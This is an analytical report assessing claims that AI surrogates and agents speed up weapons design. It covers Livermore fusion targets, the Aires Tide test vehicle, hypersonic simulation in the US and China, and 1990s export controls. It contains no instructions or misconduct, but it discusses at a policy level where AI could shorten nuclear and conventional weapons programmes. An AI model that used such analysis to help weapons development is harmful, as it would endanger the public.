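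Another Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory project, ICECap, used machine learning to optimise many features of a fusion target at once. The laboratory's *Breaking the ICE* reports that this took only a few hundred simulations and that experts had thought it unattainable. With so few runs, the search would take little computing time even if the designers never reused the model. The simulations don't establish whether the optimised target performs better under the laser, which is an important question in this field. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion*, an abstract on work with the chip company NVIDIA, describes predictive capability as limited and credits much of the field's progress to adjusting experiments by trial and error.

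NIF's hardware also limits how fast anyone can check a prediction. In early 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported that debris damage had led it to lower the maximum laser energy to 1.9 megajoules, less than the 2022 shot used. Still, NIF's staff can fire a new design and observe the result, which warhead designers cannot do.

### Agents that run the fusion simulations

Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) is a group of AI agents that takes a request in plain language, runs simulations on a supercomputer and proposes what to try next. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reported that the project's lead expected designers to consider hundreds or thousands of concepts instead of three or four. In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), the agents also build a surrogate by running a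 set of detailed fusion simulations and fitting a fast model to the results. *Optimization of multiphysics at extreme conditions with differentiable codes and agent-driven simulations* (Schill) reports that the system reached ignition, though only in simulation.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos, reports the most detailed tests. The team gave AI agents an existing surrogate for a fluid instability that matters in fusion, and compared five agent runs with 100 runs of a conventional optimiser. For one goal, all five agent runs found the best known answer in fewer than 40 queries, while many of the conventional runs got stuck on worse ones. For the opposite goal, the agents settled on a good answer but missed the best one.

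Saving queries matters little when each one takes almost no computing time, and the language model may well take longer to reply than the extra queries would. The agents could save more computing time when they run full simulations. In a larger trial they managed about 1,800 simulations, and the best design came from a follow-up study of 60 runs that the agents had proposed. Menon and colleagues argue that ordinary refinement around the best early design would have missed it.

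They may be right, but they did not give a conventional optimiser the same 1,800 runs. They say no direct baseline exists because no earlier system combines all of MADA's functions. That justifies not comparing whole systems, but they could still have compared the final designs, and someone judging the speed-up would want that comparison.

The agents' clearest benefit was saving labour. In a smaller study, they worked through 40 designs in under an hour, doing the set-up and analysis that a specialist would otherwise do. They worked less well with full autonomy. Early versions wasted computing on badly conceived runs, so the team made them ask for approval before each major step.

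The team used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 for these tests, without further training. But in its annual report, Livermore says MADA uses a "specially trained" language model, perhaps referring to another version. If ordinary commercial models are good enough, the scarce resources are the simulation programs, the supercomputers and the people who can spot a bad result.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. Most of the programme's announced projects are civilian. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts its size at $5 billion and reports that the two New Mexico laboratories will lead 13 projects, mainly on energy and minerals. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads another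 ten, in fields such as biology and Earth science, according to its *AI at LLNL*.

The weapons side is public but less visible. Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the laboratories will use Genesis, drawing on classified data, to improve warhead designs and speed up production. Williams wants to finish planned upgrades sooner and to develop new kinds of nuclear weapon beyond the current programme, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. These are intentions, and the only finished product Williams cites in support is Aires Tide.

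In July the NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Faster machines also shorten full simulations, so they will make it harder to tell how much of any future gain comes from AI.

### Aires Tide: who built it and how

The NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide on 24 June 2026 as the first tangible demonstration of Genesis. Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle that carries instruments to record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would be exposed to on the way to its target. Engineers need these measurements to design parts that can withstand such conditions.

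Four sites took part. Sandia built and tested several smaller versions and ran the drop tests, while Livermore worked on simulation and on optimising the payload. Los Alamos supplied Venado, a supercomputer built for AI, although public accounts contain little about what else its staff contributed. The Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA production site, 3D-printed the final version at its New Mexico branch.

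Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the team used AI to arrange the components inside the vehicle and to help its structure withstand heat and stress. Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead on the project, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI model to its existing simulation tools. The model ran simulations, compared the results and gave the engineers several options. El Capitan handled all the modelling of heat flow and vibration.

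In this report's terms, Aires Tide used an AI agent that called full simulations. The NNSA, Sandia and SIGNAL Media do not mention a surrogate. The team may have used one without publicising it, but the public record of Aires Tide is not evidence that surrogates speed up weapons work.

Williams describes the program behind the design as a commercial frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models on the market. The government licensed it with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases", and the laboratories ran it on classified computers with no outside connection. Williams does not name the model. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3", which could be a garbled reference to o3, the model that Livermore's fusion team used.

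Williams mentions the guardrails to reassure readers that nobody else could get useful weapon designs by asking a chatbot. Because of its special configuration, the laboratories' model may answer requests that the public version would refuse, in which case testing the public version's refusals would reveal little about the laboratories' version. But the team also needed resources that don't come with the model: its own simulation tools, two of the world's most powerful computers and a staff of weapons engineers.

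### Fifteen times cheaper and seven times faster

The NNSA says that the approach produced Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". It does not say which traditionally manufactured vehicle it used for comparison, or who built that vehicle and when.

Sandia says its researchers designed, built and tested multiple vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, a process that would normally take about two years. Those dates imply a speedup of roughly five times (24 months divided by 5). The drop tests took place later, in May, and including the time until then would make the speedup smaller.

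| What the clock covers | Time taken | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia's design, build and test period | 5 months | 4.8 times |
| October 2025 to the drop on 19 May 2026 | 6.6–7.6 months | 3.2–3.6 times |
| What "seven times faster" would require | 3.4 months | 7 times |

Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, because five months is seven times faster only if the usual time is 35 months, or nearly three years. More likely, the two figures measure different things. "Traditional manufacturing" may refer to making one vehicle, while Sandia's two years cover the project from first design to testing. But the NNSA says the product was "developed" seven times faster, so readers will naturally assume that its figure includes design.

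Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said that the laboratories were "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". That sounds like the cost of making another copy of a finished design. It may leave out the engineers' salaries, the AI licence, the early prototypes and the time on El Capitan that other users could have had. Turner told SIGNAL Media that Sandia has the data for cost and time comparisons, but the laboratory has not published them.

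Older test vehicles might be a weak baseline even in a fair comparison, because the laboratories were already looking for cheaper flight tests. In November 2025, Los Alamos and a commercial partner, UP Aerospace, launched a suborbital rocket to test a new vehicle. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos conducts rocket launch to test new concepts* (2026) presents the launch as part of a push for frequent, low-cost experiments. The useful comparison is with the best current way of getting the same data, and nobody has published that comparison.

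Work on Aires Tide began in October 2025, before the president's order launched Genesis in late November, but Sandia calls the vehicle the NNSA's first breakthrough under Genesis. Genesis may have taken over a project already under way, or preparations for Genesis may have begun before the order. Either way, the new programme can't be credited with everything that happened in those five months.

### What the drop tests showed

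The official accounts also differ on the tests. The NNSA reports two successful flights in May, in which scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sandia's release mentions one drop, on 19 May, of a half-scale version. According to SIGNAL Media's interview, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon and recovered one, which largely reconciles the two accounts. The vehicles that flew were therefore smaller than the full-size one the NNSA put on display.

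Some coverage was unclear about the dates. Aerospace Testing International opened its report by saying that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, then gave the May dates further down. Sandia did test vehicles before the end of March, and SIGNAL Media mentions wind-tunnel work, but the flights with known dates took place outside the five months.

The balloon drops also could not have reproduced the heating that the AI was supposed to help the vehicle survive. A nuclear warhead returning from space is hypersonic. Without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet would reach about 440 metres per second, around 1.3 times the speed of sound near the ground, and drag makes it slower. The drops could test the release, the stability, the instruments, and the structure under milder loads.

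Vigil (2026), in *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, reports that Sandia used a sounding rocket to collect vibration data from an actual re-entry for non-nuclear parts of the first new US nuclear weapon under development in nearly 30 years. The NNSA plans to use the measurements from this test, Aires Tide, to improve later vehicles. It has not published a comparison between those measurements and the simulations, so outsiders cannot judge whether the AI-assisted design behaved as predicted.

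### How much of the gain came from AI

Turner's account suggests that AI saved time in design. Engineers normally set up each scenario by hand, which Turner said, half-joking, takes 99% of their time. An agent that sets up and runs the scenarios frees them for other work. The account is consistent with what Menon and colleagues found with MADA.

The printer may have mattered as much as the AI, or more. The team printed the main structure in less than six days by making its pieces at the same time, and Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever". The fifteenfold saving is also in production, the stage that printing would affect. But some shapes that an AI proposes may be practical to make only with a printer, so the gains from AI and printing may not be separable even in principle.

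To separate the effects of AI and printing as far as possible, Sandia would need to compare four versions of the project: with and without AI in the design, and with and without printing. No organisation is likely to build four vehicles for this, but engineers could estimate the missing cases from past projects. They should also allow for the supercomputers, and for the good staff and quick decisions that a showcase project probably gets. Turner's main complaint was that it was hard to get several sites to share design files.

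Aires Tide is a test vehicle, not a warhead. Its designers had to fit instruments into a structure that could survive a flight, but they did not have to design a nuclear explosive or show, without a nuclear test, that one would work. Sandia describes the vehicle as a "concept demonstrator and not for production", so it also avoided the long process of approving a weapon for service. Williams acknowledges that warhead development takes years and that no single fix is likely to change that. The project is decent evidence that AI agents and 3D printing can together speed up the engineering of test hardware, but very weak evidence about warheads.

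### Secrecy and publicity

Because weapons work is classified, outsiders don't know which warhead simulations have surrogates, how large the surrogates' errors are, or what the laboratories do when a surrogate and a simulation disagree. They also don't hear about failures. McGreivy and Hakim found that even in open research on machine learning for fluids, researchers almost never report purely negative results. Results from a weapons laboratory must also pass a security review, and the laboratory's press office chooses which to promote.

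Some related science is public. The NNSA funds university research, including a centre on extreme heating described in the University of Utah's *The Tuolumne Supercomputer at LLNL* (2025), and Livermore released the data behind its PNAS surrogate. But the published work covers problems that the government considers safe to discuss, which may differ from warhead problems in the respects that matter. For example, fusion researchers can check a prediction against a new experiment, which probably makes published fusion surrogates look more trustworthy than similar models of a warhead would be.

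Officials have reasons to exaggerate, too. The NNSA unveiled Aires Tide at the Great American State Fair on the National Mall. Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026) reports that Williams compared it to the Manhattan Project and spoke of an AI race with China. In the later article, Williams argues that being able to field new weapons quickly discourages rivals from seeking an advantage with their own. If that is true, the NNSA benefits when rivals believe in the speed-up, whether or not it is real.

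Secrecy can also make the public record understate progress. The laboratories would be very unlikely to publish a surrogate that greatly improved warhead design, so the lack of public proof is not good evidence that none exists. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the public speed and cost figures make the projects look better than they are, and still not know whether the classified work is further ahead.

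Under these conditions, the laboratories' admissions of problems are often more informative than their claims of success. Ahrens and colleagues had no publicity reason to stress the shortage of test data, and Menon and colleagues gained nothing by reporting that their agents wasted computing. The Aires Tide figures should be easier to check than most, since the NNSA was willing to display the vehicle publicly. Sandia could presumably release the total costs and dates behind its comparison without revealing anything about a warhead.

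## Hypersonic vehicles and munitions: what has been reported

Simulations of hypersonic vehicles are harder to check than those of fusion targets but easier to check than those of warheads. Engineers can fly a real vehicle, but flights are expensive and ground tests reproduce only some of the conditions, so good simulation is valuable. The US and Chinese governments both fund AI research meant to improve it, and companies sell surrogates to military designers. Most public claims about the time surrogates save concern a single design step, and very few come with a test of finished hardware.

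### Why hypersonic flight is hard to simulate and to test

The kinetic energy per kilogram of the air that meets a vehicle grows with the square of the vehicle's speed. At five times the speed of sound, it is about 39 times as high as for an airliner at 0.8 times the speed of sound. At around 20 times the speed of sound, the speed that Smithsonian Magazine gives for returning craft such as the Apollo capsules, it is about 625 times as high. Much of that energy turns into heat. At the upper end of this speed range, air molecules break apart and react with each other and with the vehicle's surface.

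Hypersonic flow increases every factor that determines how much computation a simulation run takes. The program needs more cells to capture shock waves, where the pressure jumps over a tiny distance, and the thin layer of hot gas next to the surface. It needs more time steps because some chemical reactions happen much faster than the air flows past. It also needs more operations per cell because it tracks several gases at once.

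Heat also weakens and bends the vehicle's structure, which alters the airflow, which in turn alters the heating. Sun, Wang and colleagues review methods for simulating this loop in vehicles with air-breathing engines in *吸气式高超声速飞行器流-固-热耦合计算技术研究进展*. The team works at China's National University of Defense Technology, which trains officers and engineers for the armed forces. They write that it is still difficult to predict accurately how much heat reaches the surface, and that models of hot structures need more work. A surrogate trained on these simulations would reproduce their errors.

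Ground tests can answer only some of these questions. A wind tunnel can match the Mach number of a hypersonic flight, but usually not the temperature, air density and duration at the same time. According to the University of Utah, some of the temperatures that materials face are too high to reproduce in a laboratory. Suitable tunnels are also scarce. Some years ago, Smithsonian Magazine reported growing demand for Tunnel 9, one of the main American ones. Militaries presumably keep much of the resulting data secret, so universities and start-ups have little data for validating a hypersonic surrogate.

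When fitting and querying a surrogate take little time, it speeds up a search by a factor of about N/(n + k), however long each simulation run takes, because the time per run, c, cancels out. A team whose runs take ten times as long saves ten times as many hours, which helps explain why surrogates attract funding here, but it also needs ten times as many hours to produce the training set.

### Government research in the United States

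The clearest public example is SAGEST, a $16 million research centre that the NNSA funds at the University of Virginia, with the University of Utah among the partners. According to the University of Utah, the centre will develop AI-assisted simulations of extreme conditions that are too difficult or costly to test directly. The main application it gives is hypersonic flight, but it also lists energy systems, manufacturing and biomedical modelling.

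SAGEST's approach is to run simulations at several levels of detail together. Where precision matters most, a program may follow individual molecules. Doing this for a whole vehicle would take far too much computing, so a coarser program handles the overall airflow, and the two exchange information continuously. AI helps keep errors down during this exchange. Because the conventional programs stay in place, this is a hybrid rather than a full surrogate.

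Xinfeng Gao, who leads the centre, describes its core goal as building "simulations you can trust", and the project emphasises measuring uncertainty at least as much as speed. That seems the right priority when tests are scarce. The announcement gives aims but no results, so SAGEST is evidence that the NNSA considers the problem worth $16 million, but it does not yet show how well AI solves it.

The US Air Force has backed a more computationally demanding approach. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *First-Principles Simulation of Hypersonic Flight* describes a project led by Maninder Grover of the University of Dayton Research Institute and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Grover's team used a large Department of Energy award of supercomputer time to simulate the flow around an object that was also tested in a ground facility. Such work could indirectly help surrogates, which need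 training data that has been compared with real measurements.

Other researchers have replaced only part of a simulation. In an older project with NASA, Argonne National Laboratory trained a neural network to replace a large table of combustion data that a conventional program would have to hold in memory. The network reduced the memory and computing needed to simulate combustion in supersonic flow. This approach can speed up a simulation only so much, because the rest of the program runs as before. If the replaced part takes half the running time, even an instantaneous substitute can only double the speed.

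Officials who work on AI for military design are fairly cautious about it. Tegler (2026) interviewed Erica Briscoe, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, for *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development*. Asked whether these models could help the military field new equipment sooner, Briscoe replied, "That's the dream." Briscoe expects them to work for simple parts before complex systems. A complete submarine or aircraft has so many possible designs that any claim to have found the best one is hard to justify.

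Tegler also spoke to Daniel Turner of Sandia, who described Tungsten Rain, a project to design a "flight test body" with AI tools. The project may be connected to Aires Tide, which Turner also led and which Sandia was building at the time. Turner finds surrogates helpful for generating ideas quickly and thinks they can be very accurate on familiar problems. For example, aerospace companies have decades of data on winglets, the upturned tips of airliner wings, so a surrogate could probably predict the behaviour of a new winglet well. For a design unlike the training data, Turner said, an error as low as about 4% "would be astounding".

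### What companies claim

Luminary Cloud, a Californian start-up, sells surrogates for military design under the name Shift. By March 2026 it had released one each for submarines, pumps and collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Juan Alonso, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told Tegler that the company's software runs a simulation 100 times faster than the older tools common in industry, that its surrogates are accurate to within 1%, and that a customer can build one in a week instead of years.

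All three are a vendor's claims about its own product. The hundredfold gain is for the conventional simulations that Luminary runs to produce training data, not for the surrogate trained on them. Alonso did not name the older tools or the hardware they ran on. Much of the gain could come from moving the simulations to graphics chips, which customers could do without a surrogate.

Alonso acknowledged that the 1% figure depends on the quantity and quality of the training data. It's also unclear which predicted quantity the figure applies to, and whether it is the surrogate's difference from the simulation or from an experiment. A 1% difference from the simulation would be believable but unremarkable for a familiar shape, whereas for a new kind of vehicle it would be much smaller than Turner expects.

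GovExec's *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, an opinion piece urging the defence industry to adopt surrogates faster, makes a bolder claim. The writer, who has supervised research on surrogates for over a decade, reports that simulations which took six to eight hours now take about a second "without significant compromises in accuracy". That would be a speedup of 21,600 to 28,800 times per query. The piece cites no study for this claim and omits the computing needed to train the surrogates.

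By Luminary's own numbers, Alonso's one-week claim is plausible if the hundredfold figure is right. Alonso said that a training set contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of simulations. If it has 10,000 and each takes seven hours on an older tool, one machine would need 70,000 hours, or eight years, to produce the data. With software 100 times faster, one machine would need 700 hours, about a month, and five machines could finish within a week.

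But the same hundredfold speedup weakens the case for the surrogate. If a seven-hour simulation now takes about four minutes, a one-second surrogate query is around 250 times faster, not 25,000 times. A designer could simulate a few hundred shapes in about a day without training a surrogate. The surrogate becomes worthwhile for much larger searches, or when people want an immediate answer, for example while developing flight controls on a laptop.

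Luminary's best-known defence customer is Northrop Grumman, which makes bombers and missiles as well as spacecraft. In October 2025 the two companies and NVIDIA announced a surrogate for a spacecraft thruster nozzle. Northrop Grumman presented it as a step towards designing larger components or an entire spacecraft with AI. Alonso confirmed to Tegler in March that it had not yet led to any hardware. Luminary was also working with as many as six other defence firms, which Alonso declined to name. It planned to let customers run its models on their own premises for classified projects, so outsiders will probably learn very little about how those customers use them.

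Flexcompute (2026), which sells simulation software, claimed in November that it had helped Poseidon Aerospace cut 18 months from the development of an autonomous aircraft. Flexcompute describes the engineers as moving "toward flight", so part of the saving may still be a forecast, and problems found in flight tests could easily reduce it. The estimate also depends on how long the project would have taken without the software, which nobody can observe.

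Investors expect the market to grow. Deutscher (2026), in *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI*, reports one large funding round for a company in this field. The money will pay for better models and larger datasets, but it is not evidence that current models save time in weapons design.

### Chinese claims of faster weapons development

On 27 May 2026 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that scientists said AI was "massively increasing" the speed of China's weapons development. The underlying study is about rolling bearings. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*, a summary from a Mexican university, researchers at Chongqing University built an AI agent called ChatBearing and published the work in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defence-engineering journal. The agent combines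 a language model with calculation tools and a database of several thousand bearings. It calculates the loads, picks a bearing and predicts how long the bearing will last.

The agent reportedly cut the time per design from several hours to under three minutes and chose lighter bearings. The team tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric-car drivetrains. Observatorio Global UDLAP does not mention anyone building or testing the bearings the agent chose.

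Even if the figure is right, the effect on a weapon's schedule would be small. If "several hours" means four and a gearbox has ten bearings, the agent would save an engineer about one working week per gearbox. That saving is useful, and similar agents for other parts could add to it, but it is far too small to shorten a weapon's development from years to months.

Other claims concern scramjets, hypersonic engines that burn fuel in air moving through them faster than sound. Simulating one takes an enormous amount of computing. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *"Dongfang" Supercomputer Empowers Intelligent Design of Scramjet Engines* (2025) describes 210 detailed simulations that would have taken "several years" with conventional methods, but does not give the time they took. It credits the speed to a supercomputer and to a combustion model from the academy's Institute of Mechanics, neither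 of which is a surrogate.

The AI sorted and described the results afterwards. It grouped similar images of the combustion, so experts had to annotate only 16 representative images instead of more than 3,000. A model that handles both pictures and text then wrote the remaining descriptions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also reports that reaching steady combustion took at least 60% less computing than with unspecified "traditional methods". A data visualisation conference accepted the paper, and the academy's account does not mention an engine test.

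*The Computational Bottleneck in Hypersonic Development*, published by Developments Today, gives a very different version. It reports that Chinese scientists have built AI software that cuts scramjet simulation "from years to weeks", and describes the software as a surrogate that predicts how new engine designs will behave. The article relies on another news site, Interesting Engineering, and does not name an institution or a paper. It may be a distorted account of the academy's work, since both concern Chinese scramjet simulations that used to take years. If it is about a different project, the article doesn't give enough detail to check the claim. It also treats the speed-up as a sign that the surrogate is accurate, but an inaccurate surrogate would be just as fast.

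*AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design*, a South China Morning Post story by Chen, reported that a Chinese team had made progress towards AI that could design hypersonic weapons by itself. Le Jialing of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, who had advised the military on hypersonic weapons for more than three decades, led the team. Its system had learned to find most of the shock waves in wind-tunnel tests without being told what to look for. Such tests produce thousands of images a second, according to Taiwan News, and the AI labelled the shock waves by features such as location and brightness. The system could spare researchers much tedious work, but people still had to decide what to build and test.

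Asia Times relays a claim that Huang Jiangtao's team at the same centre can optimise hundreds of design variables for combat aircraft without needing more computing as the number grows. A picture caption describes this as "AI-powered design", but it sounds much more like the adjoint methods that civil aircraft designers already use, which need no AI.

Chinese specialists make more cautious claims than those in the headlines. Sun and colleagues see great potential in AI for speeding up hypersonic simulation, but they write that it is still difficult to make its results satisfy physical constraints and to control its errors.

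Security rules may also hold back Chinese use of AI agents. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that language models mostly cannot be used in sensitive weapons work in China, because the networks for that work are not connected to the internet, and that the country would need separate classified AI infrastructure. This obstacle may be short-lived, since the US weapons laboratories have already run a commercial model on isolated classified computers, and Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can install offline. Specialised surrogates don't need an internet connection.

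Experts told Euronews reporter Desmarais (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite public displays of drones and robots. The open studies cover bearings, archives of simulation results, wind-tunnel images and aircraft-shape calculations. Classified programmes may be well ahead, but the claim that AI has cut Chinese weapons development from years to months would need evidence about a whole weapon, which these studies don't provide.

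| Source | Kind of system | Stage of design | Claimed gain | Baseline stated? | Physical test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Utah, on SAGEST | Simulation with AI assistance | Research tool | None yet | Not applicable | None reported |
| Tegler, on Luminary Cloud | Conventional simulation, used to train surrogates | Comparing designs | 100 times faster per simulation | Only as "legacy" tools | No hardware yet from the Northrop Grumman work |
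| GovExec | Surrogates | Comparing designs | 6–8 hours to about 1 second | Running time only, no study cited | None reported |
| Observatorio Global UDLAP, on ChatBearing | AI agent | Choosing one component | Several hours to under 3 minutes | Yes, roughly | None reported |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI that sorts and describes images | Analysing simulations | Over 3,000 images to annotate cut to 16 | Yes, annotating by hand | None reported |
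| Developments Today | Surrogate, reportedly | Engine simulation | Years to weeks | Only as full simulation | None reported |
| Taiwan News, on the wind-tunnel study | Image recognition | Analysing test data | Faster labelling | Yes, studying images by hand | The AI analysed real wind-tunnel images |

The wind-tunnel study is the only one in the table with physical data. The AI analysed pictures from the tunnel, but the study did not test a design that the AI had proposed. The public evidence of physical testing is stronger for Aires Tide, since the NNSA at least dropped smaller versions of the vehicle from the air.

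### Missiles, drones and bombs

No public figure seems to exist for how much time a surrogate has saved on any particular munition. Luminary's published products are for aircraft, submarines and pumps. Observatorio Global UDLAP points out that missiles and drones need bearings too, but none of ChatBearing's trial cases was a munition. Secrecy could explain the gap, since Luminary won't name most of its defence customers, or there may be little to report so far. A guided weapon, which combines aerodynamics with propulsion, sensors and controls, is the kind of system Briscoe expects to be harder for AI than simple parts.

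Surrogates are probably more reliable for slower weapons than for hypersonic ones. Air flows around a drone or cruise missile below the speed of sound in much the same way as around a civil aircraft. Engineers have decades of wind-tunnel data for those conditions, and researchers have published large sets of simulations. A small drone is also cheap to fly, so its developers can find out quickly whether a prediction was wrong. But these advantages also help developers who don't use surrogates. Ordinary simulations of slow flight are well tested and take relatively little computing time, and a developer who can build and fly a new version every week may not need a surrogate at all.

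## How much of a weapons programme faster design would shorten

A surrogate speeds up only some of the work in a weapons programme. Suppose that work takes a share p of the programme's total time and becomes s times faster. The whole programme then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. With s = 100, a share of 30% gives an overall gain of about 1.4 times, and a share of 80% gives about 4.8 times. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, write that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. At 30%, that decade would shrink to seven years. At 80%, it would shrink to about two. Both shares are illustrative, since no weapons laboratory seems to have published how its programmes divide their time.

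A hundredfold gain is also a generous assumption. In the invented design search that compared a surrogate with a good optimiser, the gain was 1.4 times for a single search and 7.5 times when ten searches shared training data.

| Share of programme time | Step 1.4 times faster | Step 7.5 times faster | Step 100 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
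| 30% | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 80% | 1.30 | 3.26 | 4.81 | 5.00 |

Once a step is 100 times faster, speeding it up further achieves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining time goes on other work.

The formula holds only if the steps happen one after another. If a factory needs six years to produce a material and the design takes three years during that same period, finishing the design in a week does not shorten the programme.

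The formula can also understate the gain. A programme with five rounds of design and testing, each with three months of calculation and nine months of building and testing, would take 60 months. Instant calculation would cut that to 45 months. If better predictions also reduced the number of rounds from five to three, the total would fall to 27 months. That extra saving depends on the surrogate's accuracy much more than on its speed.

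Designers might instead use the time saved to examine more options and deliver a better weapon on the original date. The formula would show no gain in that case.

### What else takes time

A weapons programme needs controlled materials, manufacturing, physical tests, experimental data and experienced staff as well as design. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked experts how AI might affect each stage of developing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study.

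AI helps least with producing nuclear materials. It might help a state run its plants more efficiently or buy equipment covertly, but the state still has to build the plants and operate them for years. Bajema and Zarka treat this as the fundamental barrier to nuclear weapons.

Manufacturing is more open to change. The experts expected 3D printing to bring modest gains for non-nuclear parts but doubted it would help much with the most sensitive ones. The NNSA's figures for Aires Tide, seven times faster and 15 times cheaper, are for test hardware, which is a favourable case for printing.

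A surrogate may replace some physical tests of designs close to ones that engineers have already tested. It can't supply measurements that nobody has taken, and it may increase the demand for tests by producing more designs that look worth trying. States can also steal data, and Bajema and Zarka warn that weapons records become more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattack as laboratories digitise them.

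AI agents probably make the most difference to staffing. The experts stressed tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Many said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. This argument is persuasive for workshops and production lines, but less so for computing, where Livermore's agents already set up simulations, run them and analyse the results.

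The survey records opinions. It also dates from September 2025, so it is a better guide to the physical constraints, which change slowly, than to what AI models can do. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect that robotics could eventually take over some of the hands-on work.

### The 1990s dispute over supercomputers

Officials earlier debated a similar question about fast computers. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports that Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding or even assembling a device. Glenn and others feared that states such as Iraq and North Korea would use imported supercomputers to test weapons "virtually".

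The United States controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Two years later it announced that companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China. Exporters decided for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. The number of licences then fell by almost 90%, according to *Senate Hearing 105-871*.

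In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained American computers ten times faster than any previously available in the country. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1998) also reported that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had illegally received 17 computers, apparently in a separate case.

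US government departments disagreed about how much fast computers mattered to military programmes. The Commerce Department said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, while the Defense Department called fast computers an enabling technology for modern warfare and considered them important for weapons of mass destruction. When GAO asked Commerce for its evidence, it cited only a 1995 Stanford study. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report on the decision to relax the export rules, found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that such computers could no longer be controlled.

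The Department of Energy studied how much fast computers would help nuclear weapons programmes, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on the security risks, summarises the findings. The value of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the state had good test data. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of such computers than before because both had just conducted tests. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much. A new nuclear state would probably build only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

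On this account, extra computing helps most when a state has enough test data to check its simulations but not enough to do without them. *High Performance Computers*, part of the House Select Committee's inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology, is consistent with this. The committee judged that China was using such computers for nuclear weapons work but also needed software, test data and quality-controlled production to get their full value.

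Nobody produced a similar analysis for conventional weapons. Defence officials could not tell GAO how particular countries would use the computers to develop missiles or other conventional arms. In February 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* testimony reported that the government had still not explained how countries of concern could benefit from the computers.

A dispute over an export licence for India shows how hard the effect was to measure. The supercomputer maker Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a machine, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had built its own. Trade advocates called the long review a failure. Opponents of the sale replied that the review had delayed India's weapons work, but Johnston cites no estimate of the delay from either side.

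Later history supports the Energy Department's view of new nuclear states. Ashton and colleagues' figures for simulating a car imply that one current data-centre chip performs about 12 trillion operations a second, around 1,700 times the old 7,000-MTOPS limit, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Yet only North Korea has openly joined the nuclear-armed states since 1998, and it relied on explosive tests. This suggests that a shortage of computing was not what stopped other countries, but it does not prove that computing was unimportant, because inspections, alliances and politics also held them back.

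AI differs from the supercomputers of the 1990s in two ways. Those machines needed programs and specialists, whereas an AI agent can write some of the programs and do some of the specialists' work. Supercomputers were also large objects that officials could count and trace, while a trained surrogate is a file, often a small one. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 Stanford study, listed controllable hardware as one of three conditions for effective export controls and found those conditions "much weaker than in the past".

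### Who would gain first

| Actor | What mainly holds it back | Likely effect of faster design |
|---|---|---|
| Established nuclear power | Production, testing and approval | More options explored, and some time saved on new types |
| State with nuclear material but no weapon | The political decision, engineering and fear of detection | Possibly a shorter final stage |
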